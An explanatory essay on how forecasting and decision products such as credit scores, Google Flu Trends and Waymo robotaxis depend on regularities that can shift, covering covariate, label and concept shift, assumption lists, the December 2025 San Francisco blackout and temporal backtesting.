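# How algorithmic products depend on social and physical regularities, and what to do when those regularities change

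## What it means for a product to depend on a regularity

An algorithmic product is a deployed system that turns data into a forecast, a score or a decision. Examples include credit scores, weather forecasts, spam filters, hospital alerts and driverless taxis. The product includes the model or rules at its core, the thresholds, the data feeds, the staff who run it and the procedures that take over when it fails. Every such product depends on regularities, which are patterns in the world that must continue for it to work. A credit score, for instance, is useful only while the kinds of people who repaid in the past go on repaying. When a regularity breaks, the output goes wrong even if nobody has changed the code.

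The dependence is easiest to see in a learned model, whose parameters a computer has fitted to past examples. The fitted parameters summarise the past, and the product applies that summary to the future. Rules that people write by hand do the same thing less visibly. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The figure reflected a judgement about how much cash was worth reporting in 1972, and banks went on applying it after the dollar had lost most of its value.

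It is harder to check whether conditions have changed for a rule than for a learned model. A learned model usually has a training set, which someone can compare with current data. With a rule, the person who wrote it may be the only one who remembers what conditions it was meant for.

### Kinds of regularity

Some regularities are behavioural. Google Flu Trends used the number of people searching for certain words to estimate how many had influenza. This method works only while sick and healthy people keep their search habits. Google Flu Trends stopped working after a while and never recovered, which lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University attribute to a change in the relation between searches and illness.

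Other regularities are institutional. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a model that classifies taxpayers as compliant or not. When the legislature amends the tax code, the attributes that are associated with compliance change.

Infrastructural regularities include the electricity supply to the traffic lights a robotaxi relies on, and the behaviour of other people's software. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a software rule reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients taking the drug amiodarone. The reminders stopped when another system changed its internal identifier for the drug, although neither the patients nor the drug's effects had changed.

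One natural regularity is that a low barometer reading often means rain. However, *Beyond incremental processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) points out that for months after a volcanic eruption, good indicators of rain may become poor ones, while formerly poor ones start to work.

Measurement regularities are patterns in how a quantity in the world becomes a number or an image in a file. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a student project whose classifier sorted microscope images of biopsies into healthy and diseased with great success. The pathologists had prepared the two groups in separate batches, with healthy samples lit from the left and diseased ones from the right, and the classifier had learned the direction of the light. It passed cross-validation, a test on held-back parts of the same data, because the pattern held there too, but it failed on new images.

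These kinds overlap (the drug identifier is arguably also a matter of measurement), and looking for all of them matters more than classifying each one exactly.

### Three types of shift

Let X stand for what the product has as input and Y for the outcome it predicts. For a lender, X is what the application shows and Y is whether the borrower defaults. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

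P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each type of applicant is, and P(Y|X) is the default rate within each type. P(Y) is the overall default rate, and P(X|Y) is the mix of applicant types among defaulters and among repayers. Distribution shift is any difference between the P(X,Y) that generated the data used to build the model and the P(X,Y) of the applicants the model is used on.

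Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender sorts applicants only by whether their income is steady or irregular.

| | Share with irregular income | Default rate, steady | Default rate, irregular | Default rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Label shift | 22.6% | 10.3% | 35.4% | 16% |
| Concept shift | 20% | 15% | 20% | 16% |

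In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The lender advertises to freelancers, and half of the applicants now have irregular incomes. The score is still accurate for each type of applicant, but the money set aside for losses is too small. With richer inputs, the model's predictions can also become less accurate, because most models are approximations that fit best where the old data were dense. If some new applicants resemble nobody in the old data, those data provide no evidence about them.

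In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, the default rate could double from 8% to 16% while half of defaulters still have irregular incomes, as at launch, and repayers have the same characteristics as before. Bayes' rule then multiplies every applicant's odds of default by the same factor, (0.16/0.84) ÷ (0.08/0.92), or about 2.19. The ranking of applicants stays the same, but the probabilities estimated at launch are now too low. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, recommends assuming label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The assumption is less natural for loans, where income presumably affects default more than default affects income.

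In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. For example, large employers start laying people off, and the default rate among steady earners triples, while the mix of applicants and the default rate among irregular earners stay the same. The overall rate is again 16%. A lender who mistook this for label shift and multiplied everyone's odds of default by 2.19 would estimate a default rate of 10.3% for steady earners, whose true rate is 15%, and 35.4% for irregular earners, whose true rate is 20%.

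Label shift also alters P(Y|X), as the table shows, so a change in P(Y|X) is not enough to distinguish concept shift from label shift. The usual taxonomy, which *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out, therefore counts a change as concept shift only if P(X) stays fixed while P(Y|X) changes, or P(Y) stays fixed while P(X|Y) changes. Changes that fit none of the named categories are classed as "other shift". Real changes often belong there. For example, a wave of layoffs would probably change who applies for loans as well as who repays them.

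Tables of records, such as loan files, seem especially prone to changes in P(Y|X). *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders. A loan form, for example, doesn't record whether the applicant's employer is about to close. In image recognition, where people label the same picture in much the same way year after year, changes in P(X) are the more common problem.

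### The timing of a change

Webb and colleagues model time as periods in which the joint distribution is stable, with transitions between them. They call a change sudden if the transition takes no longer than a limit that suits the domain. Their example is a market crash, which they contrast with a recession, in which stock values move to a new pattern over an extended period. Their example of steady, gradual change is the introduction of chips in credit cards, when new types of fraud displaced the old ones as customers received new cards, until everybody had one.

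Recurring change brings back an earlier state, as the seasons do. If some part of the cycle is fixed, such as its length, the change is predictable and a product can prepare for it. One-off change, which Webb and colleagues call a blip, lasts briefly and then reverses. Their example is the Cyber Monday sales, though a shop with several years of records could equally treat those as recurring. For the lender, a clearer example would be a bank outage that makes a week's payments late.

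A sudden, lasting change and a one-off change look the same on the day they begin. If a product adapts to a one-off change and nobody restores the old model, it may be less accurate once that change has passed. A single wrong prediction is even more ambiguous, because it may be ordinary noise.

### Where the terms come from

Schlimmer and Granger studied that last ambiguity in a 1986 paper, an early source of the term "concept drift". Their program, STAGGER, learned logical descriptions of a category from examples. In one experiment they changed the correct definition twice, the second time from "small or circular" to "blue or green". Performance fell immediately after each change, and the program then found the new definition.

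The term "dataset shift" came later, from work on models trained once on a fixed body of data. A 2009 volume edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues popularised it. By then the problem had also been called "changes of classification" and "fracture points", among other names listed in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardise the vocabulary in 2012, with concept drift as one type of dataset shift alongside covariate shift and label shift, but *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) found that new terms had kept appearing. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y) over time, which includes covariate shift. The division into changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X) has lasted better, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still builds its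 theory on it.

### Why no method can guard against every change

Suppose the lender's applications stay the same, but everyone who would have repaid now defaults and everyone who would have defaulted now repays. In symbols, P(X) is unchanged and the new P(Y|X) equals one minus the old. Steady earners now default 95% of the time and irregular earners 80%. Because the applications are identical before and after the change, any procedure that uses only applications must return the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in at least one. Dive into Deep Learning makes this argument with cats and dogs that swap names overnight.

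The argument doesn't require an example as extreme as the flip, since the layoffs in the table also left the mix of applicants unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tests this kind of change on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club. When Solozobov altered only the relation between inputs and outcomes, four monitors that work without outcomes registered a difference of exactly zero in every time window. This result was guaranteed because nothing the monitors measured had changed, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the structure rather than a discovery.

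Even when the inputs change, they may not show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the share of irregular earners among the lender's applicants rises from 20% to 22.6%. The default rate has risen from 8% to about 8.4% if this is covariate shift, but has doubled to 16% if it is label shift. The applications alone can't distinguish the two cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the model, we can work out its accuracy on new data only if the old data, the new inputs and an assumption about the shift together determine the new P(Y|X). A method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

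Every remedy depends on something staying fixed. Reweighting old examples to match the new mix of applicants assumes a stable P(Y|X), and correcting for a new overall default rate assumes a stable P(X|Y). Collecting fresh outcomes and retraining assumes less, but the new pattern must still last longer than the outcomes take to arrive. Solozobov puts this delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. The remedies are still useful. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that extreme shifts are rare and that most tasks change slowly, which is itself a fairly reliable regularity.

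### When reliance is unwarranted

If every method must assume something, the mere fact that a product relies on a regularity is no criticism of it. A lender who replaced the score with experienced loan officers would still be relying on the past, since the officers' judgement comes from borrowers they have already met. Three questions separate acceptable reliance from the other kind:

1. Is there good evidence that the pattern will last for the period of use?
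2. Would someone notice its failure in time to act?
3. Would the loss be bearable if nobody did?

Relying on a pattern is unjustified when the answer to all three questions is no. One well-supported yes can be enough, but evidence that a pattern will last is never certain, and it is unwise to stop at the first question when a failure would be ruinous.

Often the third question, how much harm a failure would do, is enough to decide whether the reliance is tolerable. A shop's recommendation system that still offers Santa hats in January has relied on a pattern that was sure to end, but the mistake does little harm. The $10,000 rule is harder to judge. Nobody had good reason to expect stable prices for fifty years, and everybody could see inflation happening. Yet PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that in September 2026 the threshold still stood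 and the Treasury was only considering an increase. The number of reports had grown by about 62% since fiscal year 2002, and GAO thinks inflation may have contributed. Because noticing inflation had not led anyone to change the threshold, the reliance has been tolerable mainly because the harm was extra paperwork rather than collapse.

The lender's position is worse. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans a month when the layoffs begin, and expected defaults on each month's loans rise from 80 to 160. If the lender takes 18 months to notice the rise from loan outcomes, it will have taken on 1,440 extra defaults. At $5,000 each, it loses $7.2 million. A large bank could absorb that loss, but a small one might not. Studying the applications more closely would not help, because they have not changed. A small lender could watch for early missed payments, which show up sooner than defaults, or lend less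 until it has seen how recent borrowers are doing.

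## Listing the regularities a product depends on

The small lender can watch for early missed payments only if someone has realised that its score depends on borrowers keeping their jobs. Many such dependencies go unnoticed because they seem too obvious to mention or because the person who knew about them has left. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a handbook by James Dewar of the American research institute RAND, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had not anticipated or had forgotten they were making. The remedy is to write down the regularities the product depends on, and the hard part is identifying them.

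### Why a specification is not enough

Software engineers have had a principle for this since the 1990s. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* collects their definitions. A requirement, R, is something people want to be true in the world. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do to help bring that about. Domain assumptions, D, describe how the world behaves with or without the machine. The product achieves its purpose only if

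D, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from D and S by deduction. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) requires the deduction to work without further knowledge of the environment. One can therefore build the list by explaining step by step why the product will do its job and including every fact about the world that the explanation uses.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, apply the principle to a traffic light. The specification is that the light never shows green in two perpendicular directions at once, and the requirement is that perpendicular traffic doesn't collide. Meeting the specification prevents such collisions only if drivers obey the light and their cars work. The light also needs electricity. Godfrey and colleagues consider power cuts rare enough to ignore in their part of Canada. For places with a less reliable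 supply, they suggest a battery that lets the light flash red in every direction, which turns the intersection into a four-way stop.

Software that meets its specification can still fail if it relies on a false assumption. The braking logic of the Airbus A320 relied on the wheels turning whenever the plane was moving along the runway. On a wet runway, the wheels can slide over a film of water without turning. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives this as a possible explanation for a serious incident during a landing in the rain at Warsaw.

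Nobody writes down most of a learned model's specification. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) point out that the model's behaviour depends on assumptions that are only implicit in its training data. For example, a lender's requirement might be that at most 10% of loans default, and its specification might be that the system approves everyone above a certain score. To conclude that the specification meets the requirement, the lender must assume that applicants with a given score still default at the same rate as in the training data, and reading the code won't reveal that assumption.

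### Going through the product part by part

A team can find most of the premises by asking what must stay true about each of seven parts of the product: the target, the inputs, the population, the thresholds, the infrastructure, the upstream suppliers and the people who step in when the software can't handle a case.

The target is the quantity the model predicts, which is rarely exactly what the product's owner cares about. A lender cares about losing money, but its model might predict whether a borrower will miss three payments in a row. If the government lets borrowers pause their repayments, missed payments fall, but some of the losses are only postponed.

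A product depends on its inputs continuing to arrive and to mean the same thing. The thyroid reminder in Boston failed when a drug's identifier changed. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, warns that a model's predictions can get worse when another team corrects a long-standing error in an input, because the model may have learned to compensate for it. The paper also recommends regularly testing the effect of removing each input. An input that adds almost no accuracy is still one more regularity the product depends on, so removing it is often the easiest way to make the product less fragile.

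Listing the regularities in the population involves asking how people reach the product. Most of the lender's applicants may come through two brokers. The mix of applicants could change within weeks if a third broker began sending people, or if a rival stopped lending to freelancers.

Thresholds depend on facts that are not in the model. Suppose the lender earns $600 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $5,000 on each default. It breaks even on applicants whose probability of default is 600/5,600, or 10.7%, and sets its cut-off there. If higher funding costs reduce the $600 to $400, the break-even point falls to 400/5,400, or 7.4%. The lender now loses money, on average, on the applicants it approves between those two figures, even though the model is just as accurate as before. Sculley and colleagues noted that a threshold someone chose by hand for one version of a model may also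 be wrong for the next.

Infrastructure includes power, networks and maps. Upstream suppliers are the organisations whose data or software the product uses, and they make changes for their own reasons. A credit bureau may start counting old debts differently without knowing that a lender's model depends on the count. Sculley and colleagues called systems that use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge "undeclared consumers". The owners can't warn the operators of these systems about a change, so a product team benefits from making sure its suppliers know it uses their data.

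For the people who step in when the software fails, the list should record how many cases they can handle at once and whether the event that caused the failure would also keep them busy elsewhere or cut them off.

When an assumption seems too obvious to question, van Lamsweerde recommends supposing it is false and looking for something that could make it so. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, which is very likely on a hot day.

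Test failures are another source of entries for the list. Bennaceur and colleagues ran an automatic braking system through computer-generated scenarios in a driving simulator. It failed to brake properly in some scenarios with children, with pedestrians crossing from left to right and with bad weather. These failures exposed assumptions about how visible a pedestrian would be. The search varied only features that someone had thought to include, and Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim it finds every failure.

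### What to record for each regularity

An entry should be specific enough to turn out false. "The economy remains healthy" is too vague, while "steady earners default at about 5%" is something the lender can check. Each entry also needs an owner with the authority to act, the evidence that the pattern will last, a warning sign and the consequence of failure. Part of the lender's list might look like this, with invented figures:

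| What must stay true | Owner | Evidence | Warning sign | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady earners default at about 5% | Head of credit risk | Ten years of repayments, including a recession | More than 2% of new borrowers miss their first payment | 80 extra defaults a month |
| The credit bureau counts debts in the same way | Data engineer | Contract requires 60 days' notice of changes | Average reported debt moves by over 10% in a week | Wrong scores for most applicants |
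| A repaid loan earns $600 | Finance director | Funding at a fixed rate until June | Quoted funding rates rise by half a point | Losses on loans near the cut-off |
| Two loan officers can review every case the model can't score | Operations manager | 15 cases a day, against capacity for 40 | More than 30 cases in a day | Long waits, or approvals without a proper check |

The warning signs correspond to Dewar's signposts. His method concentrates on assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they were false) and vulnerable (plausible events could make them false). Planners choose signposts for these assumptions, considering how much warning each would give. They also choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. The lender's notice clause is a shaping action, and keeping an older score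 that needs no bureau data as a fallback would be a hedging action.

A warning sign is easier to act on if it includes a number, so UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles, requires safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety engineer who led the drafting of the standard, has long argued for them. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) defines an indicator as a metric, supported by evidence, that is compared with a threshold to determine whether a claim in the safety case holds. The safety case is the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

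Each of these indicators is tied to a particular claim, unlike general measures such as collisions per million miles. For a robotaxi company, one claim might be that remote staff answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds. That claim could become false well before a stranded car blocks an ambulance. Statistical monitors can help set a threshold that ordinary noise will rarely cross.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

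On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a car at a dark signal sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood at intersections and added to the congestion.

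Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and Waymo saw no notable problems for several hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

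The remaining delays affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked it. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. There had been a warning six months earlier, when the hotline failed to produce an effective response to five calls one afternoon in June 2025. Reports of stranded cars were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

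Even a small request rate can overwhelm the staff. Suppose 500 cars each encounter 20 dark signals an hour and request confirmation at 5% of them. They send 500 × 20 × 0.05 = 500 requests an hour, and the staff can answer 60. The queue initially grows by 440 cars an hour. Growth then slows because waiting cars send no new requests, but half the fleet is stopped after about 50 minutes. The queue stops growing only when 60 cars are moving and 440 are waiting, each for more than seven hours.

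None of these cars has misread a light. The missing entry is a condition on the whole fleet:

cars × dark signals per car per hour × share of signals with a request ≤ requests the staff can answer per hour

With 50 cars, the same rules would produce 50 requests an hour, and the staff could keep up. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Their earlier success was good evidence that they would work for a small fleet or in a small outage, but not for a large fleet in a large outage. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for its entire fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the blackout, or at least 35 for each worker.

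Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests by lowering the share of signals that prompt one. In the hypothetical case, that share would have to fall from 5% to 0.6% before the staff could keep up with a fleet in full motion.

Outside experts doubted that the event had been hard to foresee. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power all the time (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Koopman called the jams an "operational management failure" (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). A company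 that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam, because it has to free certain cars before others can move.

The cause of the delays is not entirely clear. CBS News reports that the cars lost their mobile connection, as some experts had suspected at the time, but Waymo's filing blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. The difference matters for the list because extra staff could help with a high volume of requests, but not with cars they can't reach.

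Regulators asked questions and made proposals but issued no findings of fault. The CPUC questioned Waymo as part of a wider rulemaking. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it was drafting rules for remote drivers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco asked both agencies to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet.

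In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor sought statewide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The DMV later barred Waymo from the state's freeways, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes that to a separate problem, cars driving through construction zones.

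### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends failed more slowly, and its upstream supplier was its own company. When Google launched it in 2008, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was publishing the share of doctor's visits that involved flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers wanted an estimate within a day. They compared 50 million search terms with past CDC figures, selected 45 and fitted an equation:

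logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q)

P is the share of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that used the selected terms, and logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). The constants β₀ and β₁ came from past data. Using the equation on new data therefore meant assuming that people's search habits would stay the same, that the search page would keep prompting people in the same way, and that the 45 terms followed flu rather than winter in general.

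The assumption about winter failed first, in 2009, when a pandemic of H1N1 influenza arrived outside the usual season and Flu Trends missed it. Google revised the model that year. In "The Parable of Google Flu" (2014), David Lazer and colleagues pointed out that the engineers had matched 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by chance. The engineers had already discarded searches about high school basketball, which is played during flu season.

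Flu Trends later erred in a different way. Lazer and colleagues found that it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. A simple projection from two-week-old CDC data was more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches evidently still contained information about flu, but the fixed equation no longer converted them into accurate estimates.

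Alarming news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted that such coverage could explain two years of overestimates, since the model had withstood earlier flu scares. They thought changes to Google's search service were a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could prompt flu searches that people would not otherwise have made. If β₁ were 1 and these prompts raised Q by half, the estimate would also rise by about half, even if no more people were ill.

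The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches about treating flu, or about telling it from a cold, rose and fell with the errors, but outsiders couldn't test the explanation directly because Google had not published the 45 terms. Google could have tested it, since its search team knew when the page changed. If a list of regularities had included search suggestions, with an owner whom the search team had to notify of changes, the notice might have prompted a check. Even without that entry, comparing the estimates with the CDC's weekly figures would have revealed a persistent overestimate within a few months.

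### Ranking the entries and finding shared causes

No list can be complete, because any general statement about the world may have what Jackson calls "an unlimited number of exceptions". A team also cannot watch every entry equally closely. Godfrey and colleagues recommend weighing the probability that an assumption fails against the harm its failure would cause. That harm depends heavily on how long the failure goes unnoticed.

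Suppose the lender puts the chance of mass layoffs at 5% a year. With the $7.2 million loss calculated earlier for an 18-month delay, the expected cost is $360,000 a year. An unannounced change at the credit bureau might have a 50% chance, but if the data engineer notices within a day and the damage is $20,000, the expected cost is $10,000. Mass layoffs therefore rank far higher despite being less likely. These probabilities are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the order.

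The lender can use the same arithmetic to value a warning sign. If watching for missed first payments lets it notice the layoffs after four months instead of 18, the loss falls to $1.6 million and the expected cost to $80,000, so the warning sign is worth up to $280,000 a year. A small lender that could not survive losing $7.2 million should put the layoffs at the top of its list, whatever their expected cost.

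A company that ranks entries one at a time can badly underestimate the chance that several fail together. Suppose a robotaxi company lists widespread traffic-signal outages, overloaded remote staff and depots without power, and gives each a 1% chance on any given day. If the three were independent, they would coincide on one day in a million. But if a city-wide blackout causes all three and has a 0.1% chance on any given day, they coincide on at least one day in a thousand.

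San Francisco's outage knocked out the traffic signals. It also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, so the company began recalling cars at about 3 pm. Calls to the city's emergency number were about 40% above average that day, so the dispatchers waiting on Waymo's hotline were unusually busy too.

A list organized by the parts of the product tends to hide such connections, because the entries are on different lines and have different owners. It helps to go through the list again, once each for a blackout, an earthquake, a recession and a supplier's failure, and mark every entry that the event would break. Smith wants emergency plans to consider lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads together, and SFMTA wants companies to rehearse their plans with city agencies, which may know of connections the companies have missed. If one event would break both a regularity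 and the procedure for coping without it, that pair should move to the top of the list, however low each entry ranked on its own.

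## Testing the dependence before release

Once a team has ranked the regularities its product depends on, it can test many of them before anyone uses the product. The easiest test is a replay of past events, which needs only dated records. Stress tests take more work, because someone has to find or make data in which a particular regularity fails. Worst-case measures need little computing but a lot of judgement about which result matters and which shifts are plausible.

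### Setting up a temporal backtest

A temporal backtest trains a model on data up to some date and tests it only on later data. Suppose the lender wants to know how a score released on 1 January 2023 would have performed. It can test on loans issued after that date, but the training data must stop at loans issued by the end of June 2021, because the lender takes about 18 months to find out whether a loan will default. Loans issued in the 18 months before release belong in neither set, since the lender would not yet have known their outcomes.

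Training on those later outcomes would be a form of leakage, which means using information that nobody would have had when making the prediction. Leakage is easy to overlook. Many databases keep only the latest value of each field, so the record of a 2021 application may show the applicant's debts in 2024, after the default. An analyst may fill in missing incomes with an average over all years, or try twenty models on the test period and report the best. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models on tabular data, and found leaks in 11. Among the datasets without such defects, 53 probably changed over time, but only 15 came with the dates a backtest needs.

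Pretrained models add another form of leakage. A company that buys a general-purpose forecasting model may not know what data it was trained on, and those data may include the test period. *Impermanent* (Garza and Rosillo, 2026) avoids this by scoring forecasts of events that have not happened yet, such as the daily activity of 400 popular software projects. A lender can do the same by running a pretrained model on new applications without using its predictions in lending decisions, though it must wait for the outcomes.

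The common alternative to a backtest is a random split, which holds out a random sample of records from the whole period. It usually makes a model look more accurate than it will be in use. Suppose a town's factory closed in March 2020. Some of its workers' loans will land in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can score well by learning that applicants from that town defaulted that spring, even though this won't help it assess next year's applicants.

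A random split is still right for some purposes. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, gives the example of two people with the same transaction records. One wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. A random split suits that task because the unexamined transactions come from the same period as the examined ones. The other wants to stop new frauds as they happen, which requires a split by date.

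The choice of split can also change which model performs best. Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight datasets with dates, including data on loan defaults and delivery times, and tested four models on random and time-based splits of equal size. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test data came from a later period. A team that compared them on a random split could overestimate the benefit of choosing XGBoost.

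A single date boundary tests the model against whatever happened next, which may have been unusually calm. It is better to move the boundary and repeat the test. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, arrange the results in a matrix in which M_ij is the accuracy, in period j, of a model trained on all data up to period i. They summarise it with

decay = average of M_ii − average of M_ij over all j > i

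The first average covers held-out data from the latest training period, and the second covers all the later periods. The lender's matrix should account for the 18-month delay, so that each model trains only on outcomes known at its release.

### How much accuracy models lose

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports backtests on six tasks. Most are scored by the percentage of correct answers. Predictions of death in hospital are scored by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

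| Task | Score on the training period (%) | Score on later years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling male from female students in yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Predicting readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Predicting death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Classifying news headlines by topic | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Classifying research papers by subject | 53.8 | 45.9 |

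The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives an average fall of 20%, but these figures average about 11.5 points, or 15% of the original score. Neither average is an estimate of how much a typical product's performance will fall, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell substantially. The decline also wasn't always steady. The yearbook models, trained on portraits from before 1970, did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

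Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how error grows with a model's age, meaning the time since its training. They paired four common types of model with 32 datasets and simulated 20,000 releases for each of the 128 pairs. Each simulation picked a release date t₀ and an age dT at random, trained the model on the year before release and calculated

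E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since release.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the pairs. That figure is cited too widely, given that they don't say how large a rise in error counts as degradation. Fifteen of the datasets cover flight delays at American airports, eleven cover share prices, and only the remaining six cover hospitals and weather. The researchers also kept only pairs that predicted well at first and left out data with abrupt changes. Those choices suit a study of slow ageing, but they make 91% a poor estimate of the risk to any particular product.

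Vela and colleagues found that on one dataset a neural network worked well for a year and then failed badly, while a simple linear model trained on the same records stayed accurate. They conclude that ageing is separate from change in the data, which seems too strong. The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X,Y), so a lasting rise in expected error means that this distribution has changed, even if a graph of the outcome looks smooth. But the same change can evidently make one model fail and leave another accurate, so a team has to backtest the specific model it plans to release.

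Some errors also rose and fell on a yearly cycle, even in airport and hospital data with no visible seasonal pattern. A test period should therefore cover at least a full year. Vela and colleagues also plot, by model age, the probability that a model's squared error is still less than double its initial level. A lender could use such a curve to decide how long it can use a scoring model before reviewing it.

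The model whose accuracy falls least can still be the less accurate one on later data. In Holzinger and Colletti's version of the yearbook test, the best convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image, scored about 92.8% on the training period and about 79% on later years, a drop of nearly 14 points. A small, plain network dropped only 7.1 points but scored roughly 62% on later years. Holzinger and Colletti warn that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust, but the convolutional networks lost their advantage only on the most distant years.

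Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, counts the model whose performance drops less on later data as the winner. In predicting deaths in intensive care, a neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.760 on later patients, while a regression with a few inputs chosen by experts stayed between 0.716 and 0.739. The regression won by this criterion, although the neural network still ranked later patients more accurately. The later score matters more than the drop when choosing a model, but the drop matters for planning, because a hospital that had based its staffing on the AUC of 0.954 would have been badly prepared.

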